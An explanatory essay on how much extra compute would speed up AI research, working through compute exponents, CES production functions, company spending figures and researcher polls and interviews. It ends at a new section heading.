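# Does ten times more compute make AI progress ten times faster, and is there already enough of it?

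## What does the question ask?

Progress in artificial intelligence comes from people who think of new methods and computers that test them. Researchers call the computing side *compute*, which can mean the calculations a company's chips perform or the money the company pays for them. The leading developers buy far more compute each year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, the publications list of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

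Suppose the number of chips grew tenfold while the researchers stayed the same. AI might improve ten times faster, or no faster at all if the researchers already have more chips than ideas worth trying. The true speedup is probably somewhere in between. Knowing its size would help us predict how much a chip shortage would slow AI progress, and how much a large workforce of AI researchers would speed it up if the supply of chips did not grow.

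An early version of the question appears in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which takes up a broader idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better machine still, and so on. Yudkowsky argues that whether this process keeps accelerating or dies out depends on the returns to reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking comes from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He wanted growth curves that evidence could contradict, such as one giving the strength of chess programs as a function of computing resources and the time engineers spend on the code.

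Chess illustrates why the two inputs need separate treatment. If the program stays the same, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, but better code has produced larger gains. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. He thought progress in AI more broadly had also come mostly from software.

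That lesson does not fully apply today. In the chess comparison, the hardware only runs the program, but AI companies now also use their hardware to find better programs by trial and error. Yudkowsky listed the trade-off between smarter researchers and a thousand times the computing power among the questions on which he expected no strong data.

### What AI companies use compute for

AI companies use much of their compute for research and development, which the popular picture of training models and running them for customers mostly leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes this work. Before a company trains the model it will release, it runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data, checks which ideas work and trains models that it never releases. The final training run accounted for only 9.6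 per cent of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year.

Those are shares of spending. The experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably smaller, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as jobs fail and people stop to debug. The OpenAI figure also depends on several estimates. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to get about $5 billion for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion for running models. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the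 year. Final runs would still be a minority even if the totals were off by a good deal.

Running a finished model is called *inference*, and most people use AI this way, as a service. Anthropic's filing for a share sale reports spending of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27 per cent of this went to running models for paying customers, down from 44 per cent a year earlier, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds.

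"Internal use" has become a large item because the companies' researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that write code and run tasks on their own. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. The dollar figures use the prices that outside customers pay, so the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that this spending was doubling roughly every month.

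These uses affect the pace of research differently. Serving customers brings in money for more chips but doesn't test research ideas. A final training run mainly produces a model using methods the company has already chosen, though it also shows researchers whether those methods work at full size. Agents do researchers' work, so they count as part of *research labour*, the thinking and engineering that go into AI research, whether people or machines do it. The remaining use is *experiment compute*, the compute used to try out ideas. If someone asks what ten times the compute would do for research, with the researchers unchanged, they are asking about ten times the experiment compute.

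Outsiders can rarely see how much compute a company uses for AI research and development. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The world's total AI compute is an even poorer guide. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of it at the end of 2025, and other companies use AI chips for things like recommending videos and products. The compute used to train a company's newest model is not a good substitute either. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

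### Speed and level

To say how fast research goes, one needs a measure of what it produces. The usual choice is *software efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. If a new training method lets a company reach the same test scores with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Multiplying it by physical compute gives *effective compute*: 100 units of compute with the doubled efficiency do the work of 200 units with the old software. *Research speed* is then the rate at which software efficiency grows. Writing A for software efficiency,

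research speed = (dA/dt) / A,

the proportional improvement per unit of time.

"Software" here covers training data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the gains, so the common name "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer. Much of the measured improvement may also come from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If so, measured efficiency rises because of bigger runs as well as new ideas.

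Twice the speed means the same improvement in half the time. If AI improves threefold a year, for example, then at double speed it improves threefold every six months. Because growth compounds, that is ninefold a year, not sixfold.

This way of counting also separates a faster rate of progress from a one-time jump. Suppose two companies each improve their software threefold a year, and each receives ten times as many chips as it has now. The first uses them all for a larger final training run. Its effective compute jumps tenfold at once, and its software then keeps improving threefold a year. The second gives the chips to its experimenters, and suppose this doubles its research speed. After one year it is only three times ahead of where it would have been, so someone who looked only at that year's models would wrongly conclude that the first company's research had sped up. After two years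 the second company is nine times ahead of where it would have been. It passes the first company's tenfold gain soon afterwards, and reaches 27 times after three years.

Research itself can also progress in jumps. If a team has a year's worth of good ideas waiting for machine time, a large delivery of chips will produce a burst of findings, and then the pace will settle to the rate at which the team thinks of new ideas. A measurement during the burst would overstate the lasting effect. A later measurement could understate the effect of compute, because the easy discoveries may come first, and the speed-up from even a permanent increase in compute would then fade as the remaining ideas get harder. A fair test compares two labs that have the same knowledge but different amounts of compute.

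### The compute exponent

The *compute exponent* compresses the answer into one number. It is the percentage rise in research speed that follows from one per cent more experiment compute, with research labour fixed. With an exponent of 0.5, one per cent more compute gives about half a per cent more speed. For larger changes the percentages compound, and the rule becomes

new speed / old speed = (new compute / old compute)^e,

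where e is the exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies speed by 10^e. The table works this out for a few values (0.67 stands for two thirds).

| Compute exponent | Speed with twice the compute | Speed with ten times the compute | Compute needed for ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | about 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 1.6 | 4.6 | about 32 times |
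| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 times |

Ten times the compute makes progress ten times faster only if the exponent on compute is 1. A lower exponent means diminishing returns, but the effect can still be very large. At 0.5, ten times the compute would shorten a decade of research to a little over three years.

Modest differences in the exponent also matter more when the change in compute is larger. If compute doubles, exponents of 0.3 and 0.67 give about 1.2 and 1.6 times the speed, which are hard to tell apart in practice. For the thousandfold increase that Yudkowsky had in mind, they give about 8 and 100 times the speed, so experience with small changes in compute is a weak guide to large ones.

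The same rule can be used to calculate the exponent from an observed speedup. If a lab doubled its experiment compute and its research speed rose by a quarter, with nothing else changed, the exponent would be about 0.32 (the logarithm of 1.25 divided by the logarithm of 2). That condition is hard to meet, because a growing company usually hires people while it buys chips.

The table also assumes that the exponent stays the same over the whole tenfold range, but it may well fall as compute grows and the number of researchers doesn't. If it were 0.5 for roughly the first tripling of compute and 0.2 for the second, ten times the compute would give 2.2 times the speed instead of 3.2. How the exponent changes depends on how far compute can replace research labour, which economists describe with a *production function*, a formula that relates inputs to output.

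### Enough compute, or too little?

The compute exponent determines how much faster research would go with more compute if nothing else changed. Whether research already has all the compute it can use is a separate question, and so is whether doubling both people and compute would double the speed. People often confuse these questions, partly because "compute is the limit" and "we have enough compute" sound like answers to a single yes-or-no question, but most positions fall between the two.

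An example from Yudkowsky illustrates the extremes. Astronomers schedule every minute on their large telescopes. If they could all suddenly think twice as fast, he remarks, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Most other laboratories, though, shut down overnight so that the staff can sleep. A second set of instruments would barely speed up such a laboratory, but researchers who needed no sleep would.

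AI research is in a *compute bottleneck* if more research labour would add little because compute for experiments is scarce. It has reached *compute saturation* if more experiment compute would add nothing because something else limits progress, which means the compute exponent is zero. Neither label fits an exponent of, say, 0.4, where more compute helps a good deal and more or better researchers may help as well.

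*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, presents a sceptic's intuitive case for a compute bottleneck. The sceptic argues that nobody can work out from first principles which machine learning methods will succeed, so researchers have to run experiments, which take compute. Past some point, it therefore makes no difference how many brilliant AI systems are writing the code. Forethought does not accept this conclusion, and thinks there is a good chance that compute would hold back self-improving AI only at a late stage. The premise that every experiment needs compute is also weaker than it may look, because it shows that research would stop without compute but not how much faster it would go with ten times as much.

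Reports of chip shortages and busy machines are also poor evidence, on their own, of whether researchers have enough compute. A company can be short of chips for its customers while its researchers have plenty, or the reverse. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware, and explained that customers want more than it can supply.

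Under saturation, time can limit the pace of research even when there are enough people. A three-month experiment takes three months however many others run beside it, and some experiments make sense only after earlier ones have produced results. Teams also duplicate work when they pursue the same idea. For both reasons, doubling people and compute together might not double the speed of research. This loss is the *parallelisation penalty*. If one per cent more compute adds 0.4 per cent to research speed and one per cent more labour adds another 0.4 per cent, each has an exponent of 0.4, and doubling both multiplies speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The two exponents would have to sum to 1 for speed to double.

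Yudkowsky thought that this penalty is large in human science. He pointed out that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Intel spent around 17 per cent of its sales on research, so he reckoned that doing this would have been difficult but possible. He inferred that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that must come after the current ones. The evidence is thin, since it concerns what one company chose not to do. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may instead have been waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

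## What does tenfold compute do if research effort stays fixed?

A company that suddenly had ten times the chips but the same researchers could do a larger training run, for a one-time jump in progress, or run more experiments, for faster research. Current growth rates give an estimate of the jump, and a production function gives an estimate of the speedup.

Companies reach ten times the compute gradually. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI. Both companies also hire people over that time, so their growth does not show the effect of compute alone.

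### Training a larger model

The benefit of a larger training run can be expressed as time saved. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a single tenfold step is worth

log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years,

or about ten months of ordinary progress.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the current fivefold rate for compute, which covers the leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI puts the 90 per cent interval at four to six. The threefold rate for software is an older estimate, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold growth, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and having ten times more compute saves only seven months. The saving is twelve months if software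 efficiency grows twofold a year and five months if it grows fiftyfold. Faster progress reduces the saving because the company would have made the same gains sooner without the extra compute.

Training compute may also have grown more slowly recently. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025, and Ho notes that models improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If only software were improving, at his rate of tenfold a year, ten times the training compute would be worth a full year of progress.

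Test results provide a check that doesn't rely on guesses about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many AI tests into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to put the gain at about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Ten times the compute would therefore add about 15 points. By comparison, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering.

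Another measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that one per cent more training compute raises the time horizon by about 0.454 per cent if the methods stay the same. Ten times the compute would then make it about 2.8 times as long. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

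| Measure | Usual progress | Effect of ten times the training compute | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, software growing threefold a year | 15 times a year | 10 times | 10 months |
| Effective compute, software growing tenfold a year | 50 times a year | 10 times | 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 15 points | 13 months |
| METR time horizon, 2019–2025 | doubles every 7 months | 2.8 times | 11 months |

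The rows are not quite consistent. With a slope of 6.5, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold a year, well below the 15-fold and 50-fold growth rates. Either the slope is too steep for recent models, or the growth rates are too high. The effective-compute rows also treat ten times the compute as equivalent to software ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this holds only if new methods help small and large training runs equally.

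The practical effect of the improvement is harder to estimate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess for AI systems that already match good professionals. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and a twentyfold improvement in rank. An AI as good as the 1,000th best software engineer would move up to about 50th. The essay also estimates the gain at roughly one standard deviation per tenfold increase. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The essay is explicitly speculative, and its figures apply to a mixture of better software and larger training runs.

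A company that gains ten months this way stays ten months ahead if training compute keeps growing and software keeps improving at their usual rates, not counting any help the better model gives the company's researchers.

### Running more experiments

To work out what more experiments would do, one needs a production function for compute and research labour. Most of the debate uses the *constant elasticity of substitution* formula, or CES, which economists use to relate a country's or a factory's output to its labour and machinery:

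R = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research speed, C is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is expressed as a multiple of its present value, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters at the start, where it equals the compute exponent for any value of ρ.

The parameter ρ (rho) governs what happens after that. It cannot exceed 1, and it determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ:

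σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The elasticity σ describes how a company responds to prices. If compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

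With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, ten times the compute turns C^ρ into 10^−0.4, or 0.398. Labour has not changed, so L^ρ is still 1, and the average of the two is 0.699. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives 2.4, so research goes 2.4 times as fast. If compute grew without limit and the number of researchers stayed the same, C^ρ would shrink to zero and the speedup would approach a maximum of 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7.

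The table repeats the calculation for other values, still with equal weights.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with ten times the compute | Speed with a hundred times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 1 | unlimited | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

The formula is undefined when ρ is 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it becomes C^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the *Cobb-Douglas* function. In that case, the compute exponent stays the same however much compute grows. When ρ is negative, the exponent falls as compute grows. At ρ = −0.4, for example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.28. When ρ is 1, compute and labour are perfect substitutes, and their contributions add up.

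The economists Jones and Tonetti attribute such ceilings to "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, fast-improving machines take over most tasks, but output is still limited by the tasks left to humans, who improve slowly. They calculate that by 2040 output would be only 4 per cent higher than without the acceleration from automation. In a laboratory with ten times the chips, the weak link would be the researchers, who still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

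For a tenfold increase in compute, though, the speedup depends only modestly on ρ. It rises from 2.4 to 3.2 times as ρ goes from −0.4 to 0, a range that covers much of the debate. The ceilings are far apart, but research with ten times the compute is still some way below them.

The weight on compute makes a larger difference. In the Cobb-Douglas case, ten times the compute gives 2.2 times the speed if that weight is one third and 4.6 times if it is two thirds. With a ρ of −0.4, the figures are about 1.8 and 3.6. Equal weights are a convenient assumption, and they would be wrong if either input were already very scarce.

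A company's budget gives some indication of its compute exponent. If an extra dollar spent on chips bought more research than an extra dollar spent on staff, a sensible company would move money from staff to chips until both bought the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's exponent then equals its share of the research budget, provided that doubling every input doubles research effort. A company that spends half its research budget on experiment compute would therefore have a compute exponent of about 0.5. If the company has misjudged what its chips are worth, its budget share reflects that misjudgment instead of the true exponent.

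### When would ten times the compute mean ten times the speed?

Even perfect substitutes give only 5.5 times the speed in the table, because half of the contribution comes from labour, and labour hasn't grown. To get the full tenfold gain, one has to change the weight. Setting R and C to 10 and L to 1 in the formula, and raising both sides to the power ρ, gives

10^ρ = a × 10^ρ + (1 − a), or (1 − a) × (10^ρ − 1) = 0.

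Unless ρ is 0, the second bracket cannot be zero, so a must be 1. When ρ is 0, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition is 10^a = 10, so a must again be 1. This puts all the weight on compute and none on labour.

The same conclusion follows without algebra. The CES formula has *constant returns to scale*, so ten times the compute and ten times the labour together give ten times the speed. If the extra compute alone produced that gain, the extra labour would add nothing. So if more or better researchers would speed up AI research, ten times the compute alone must give less than ten times the speed, unless research has increasing returns, meaning that doubling both inputs more than doubles the speed. The parallelisation penalty suggests smaller returns.

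Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which compute is the only input. They wanted to forecast what would happen to METR's time horizon if the growth of compute slowed. The time horizon in their model depends on effective compute, and software efficiency, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to", E is experiment compute, and β and λ are positive numbers. A larger β means that new improvements become harder to find more quickly as software gets better. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up research more. The formula has no term for researchers.

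They make this assumption partly because compute may be the main constraint on progress and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption also rules out a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more hardware. Dividing the equation by A gives research speed, which is proportional to A^−β × E^λ. Ten times the compute therefore gives 10^λ times the speed at first, which is tenfold only if λ is 1. If experiments overlap or have to wait for one another, λ is below 1 and the initial speedup is less than tenfold, even with labour removed from the model.

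The higher speed also fades, because the term A^−β shrinks as software improves. In the long run, software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If a company's experiment compute jumps tenfold once and then grows at the same percentage rate as before, its research speed returns to the old rate, but its software remains better than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 10^(λ/β). Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95, which would make that factor 8.9. They estimate that half of such an adjustment takes a matter of months.

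On these numbers, running ten times as many experiments also ends in a one-time gain. That gain is slightly smaller than the gain from a training run ten times as large, and it takes longer to arrive. Research would stay faster only if compute kept growing at a faster rate. The CES table gives the speed of research just after the increase, before the remaining ideas get harder to find.

A company with ten times the compute for research and development could expand both its training runs and its experiments tenfold by dividing the compute between them as it does now. Effective compute would rise tenfold immediately and eventually about 89-fold.

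In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to their compute-only model in Cobb-Douglas form. They give labour an exponent of 0.67 and compute 0.33, again from estimates for OpenAI, and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by half in the compute-only model and by about 45 per cent with labour included. They conclude that their predictions barely change.

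Leaving out labour makes little difference to that result because staff numbers were growing slowly, so labour contributed little to growth even though its exponent was twice that of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite newer estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two to threefold a year. At those rates, and with compute growing fivefold a year, the cut would be closer to 40 per cent. With ten times the experiments and no growth in labour, including the labour term reduces the lasting gain in software efficiency from 8.9 times to about 2.1 times.

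Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that training compute varied while the methods stayed roughly the same. The time horizon rose fairly steadily over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some sign of levelling off at the top. This supports their estimate of the effect of a larger training run, though they acknowledge that other models could fit the same results. The results do not help to choose between the two versions, because they do not test whether experiments or researchers limit the discovery of new methods.

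### Borrowing an estimate from factories

The reference value of −0.4 for ρ comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used it to argue against a runaway improvement in software. How soon large numbers of AI researchers would run into a compute bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution. According to the essay, nobody had a good estimate of this for AI research, so it used a 2014 paper by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

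Epoch AI argues that complementary inputs are common in the rest of the economy, so we should expect them in AI research too unless there is evidence to the contrary. It adds that, among the fields of software it had examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter. Software libraries and coding tools had also taken over much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of discoveries. The essay calls all this evidence low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

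Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that the factory estimate is a reason for some caution, but thinks compute and labour can replace each other more easily in AI research. Both he and Epoch AI ask what happens when research labour grows enormously and compute stays fixed, which is the reverse of the tenfold question. With equal weights, the formula gives the same ceilings in both cases, but not all of Davidson's objections apply to the tenfold question.

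Some problems apply to any use of the factory figure. Such estimates are hard to make, and they typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A tenfold change goes well beyond that, and Davidson was considering changes by factors of many thousands. Economists use the CES formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over so wide a range.

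He also points out that estimates of elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have in plenty. Something similar could happen with chips. Researchers who suddenly had ten times as many might at first waste a good part of them on careless experiments, and later set up automatic searches through thousands of variants they once had to choose between by hand. A measurement soon after the chips arrived would then understate how far compute can replace labour.

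Other objections concern only labour. The factory data show what happens when a plant employs more workers. In the scenario Davidson considers, the AI researchers also become smarter and think faster, which is a good reason to distrust the estimate for his purposes. But this objection doesn't apply to a laboratory whose researchers stay the same.

Davidson relies most on the ceilings. With a ρ of −0.4, unlimited superhumanly intelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. He finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible because such researchers could gain so much by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping unpromising ones early. Factories have few equivalents to these savings. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, though he suggests that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

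The disagreement matters a great deal for a runaway process but makes little difference here. In Davidson's range, ten times the compute gives 2.8 to 3.2 times the speed, compared with 2.4 for the factory estimate. Even the full range of economic estimates he reports, from −1.2 to −0.15, gives 1.7 to 2.9 times the speed with equal weights. More recent attempts to measure the elasticity in AI companies have not settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four companies and got opposite answers from two versions of the formula.

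The two versions differ in what they count as the compute input, which Davidson also addresses in another objection. He argues that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that experiments are informative only if they are close in size to the largest training runs, for example if they use one per cent as much compute. On that view, a company that makes its final training run ten times larger must also make each experiment ten times larger. Ten times the experiment compute would then run the same number of useful experiments as before, and research would go no faster.

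Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of these large experiments than it once could. Yet software progress has not slowed down as the sceptic would expect. His figures cover the whole world, though, and a single company that increased its experiment budget in step with its training runs could have kept running as many large experiments as before.

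## What do AI researchers say more or less compute would do?

Another way to estimate the compute exponent is to ask people who do or study AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has given an unusually definite answer. He expects that with a fifth of the compute and the same human researchers, algorithms would improve about half as fast. (He expects a larger slowdown once AI systems do the research, since they need compute to run.)

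Greenblatt assumes the Cobb-Douglas formula for changes of this size. He gives compute an exponent of about 0.5, so cutting compute to a fifth slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. He also derives an exponent of 0.43 from survey figures behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, which gives a factor of 2.0. With ten times the compute, research would go 3.2 times as fast if the exponent is 0.5 and 2.7 times as fast if it is 0.43. Both figures assume that the same exponent applies to gaining compute as to losing it. The 0.43 is also based more loosely on what researchers said than its two decimal places suggest.

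### The polls behind the 0.43

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) wanted to know how fast research would go if everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast. They would have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work, so the answer depends on how much the shortage would slow them down.

Two informal polls asked people how compute affects the speed of their own research. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster they would progress with ten times the compute, and the median answer was towards the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times as fast. On Slack, six AI safety researchers estimated their speed with ten times their current compute and with a tenth of their current compute. With ten times the compute, the median was 1.18 times their current speed, and answers ranged from 1.01 to more than 1.5. With a tenth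 of the compute, the median was 0.6 times their current speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 to 1 (no slowdown).

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that the Slack group needed less compute for its work than the Twitter group, which might need less than researchers at the leading companies. They therefore used their judgement to lower the 0.6 to 0.4. Then they extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22 per cent of the normal speed. Researchers working 30 times as fast would therefore make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22).

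An exponent of 0.43 reproduces the last result (30 × 30^−0.43 is also about 7), so Greenblatt's figure probably comes from that result. If so, it depends on the median of six people's answers, an adjustment for how they differ from researchers at leading companies, and an extrapolation.

The table converts each answer into a speed of AI progress with ten times the compute. For answers about losing compute, the conversion assumes that speed scales as compute raised to a constant exponent.

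| Answer | Change in compute | Speed | Exponent | Speed with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate | a fifth | about 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusted figure | a tenth | 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Slack poll, less compute | a tenth | 0.6 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Slack poll, more compute | ten times | 1.18 | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Twitter poll, more compute | ten times | 1.2 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.30 | 1.2 to 2 |

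The higher figures all come from questions about losing compute. When people considered ten times the compute directly, the typical answer was at most twice the speed.

### Why losing compute differs from gaining it

Losing compute hurts a team more than gaining the same amount helps, because the team would add experiments it had previously left out, which are presumably less promising than the ones it would have to drop. Extra compute also helps less because the team needs people to design the new experiments and read the results.

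The CES formula has this property whenever compute and labour are complements. With equal weights and the factory value of −0.4 for ρ, ten times the compute makes research 2.4 times as fast, but a tenth of the compute makes it about 4.1 times slower. Greenblatt's estimate therefore gives a different tenfold figure if one keeps his answer and changes the formula. For a fifth of the compute to halve the speed at a ρ of −0.4, the weight on compute has to be about 0.35. Ten times the compute then gives

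[0.35 × 10^−0.4 + 0.65]^(−2.5) = 1.8

times the speed, well short of 2.7. Greenblatt offered his estimate for a moderate loss from the current level, so he isn't committed to either number.

The six researchers on Slack gave answers with the same asymmetry. Their two medians fit the CES formula if the weight on compute is about 0.12 and ρ is about −0.57, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.64. That is close to the 0.7 from American factories, but with so few respondents the match is probably luck. With these values, unlimited compute would make the group only about a quarter faster. Safety researchers who need little compute could well be that close to saturation while researchers who train large models are far from it.

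Gaining compute might instead change the pace of progress more than losing it would, because some methods work only in large models, and a team with ten times the compute could test them for the first time. A researcher's estimate of the effect of losing compute would not include this benefit.

### Interviews about unlimited help

Researchers have also considered the reverse case, in which labour becomes abundant. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies.

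Each person then estimated how long a given amount of ordinary progress would take.

| Interviewee | Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

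Interviewee 4 expected the speedup to fade over a decade, while interviewees 1 and 5 expected it to grow. All of the speedups are far below 900, and most interviewees said the main reason was the time experiments take to run. One said that a lack of compute was already holding back experiments, because a backlog of jobs was waiting to run. Another listed many possible improvements, such as changes to a model's architecture or training data, but said that each would still need compute for testing.

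Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team with only small models could have tested the method and wrongly rejected it.

The interviewees also saw ways to learn more from the same compute. Besides running better-designed, smaller and shorter experiments, as Davidson expects, AI workers could catch subtle bugs before an experiment starts. They could also put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or *fine-tuning*, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. One interviewee thought a lack of talent limited fine-tuning more than a lack of compute did.

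Estimates of these gains varied widely, from 5 per cent to tenfold for running experiments at smaller scale and from 5 per cent to a hundredfold for dividing resources better among projects. One researcher thought that most competent people already design experiments about as well as anyone could, and that noise in the results limits the gains from better choices. The separate estimates also seem too high when combined. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's gains together and got an average speedup of about 14 times, while the same people's estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5 times.

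### From abundant labour to abundant compute

The researchers interviewed expected compute to be the main limit, but it takes strong assumptions to conclude from this that ten times the compute would help a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent progress to larger training runs, so they double the average answer to get a speedup of about ten for software alone. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, 900 times the labour gives this speedup if labour has an exponent of 0.34. With constant returns to scale, the exponent on compute is then 0.66, and ten times the compute would give 4.6 times the speed.

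But the CES formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2 also gives about ten times the speed for 900 times the labour, while ten times the compute with today's labour gives only 2.8 times the speed. So compute can become the main limit after labour has grown 900-fold without being the main limit today. The interviewees were mostly describing the company with 900 times the labour, except for the one who mentioned the backlog.

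Forethought also mentions interviews that Epoch AI published in 2024. The interviews focused on which tasks make up AI research and when AI systems might take them over, so they are less directly relevant to the value of compute.

### Skill against compute

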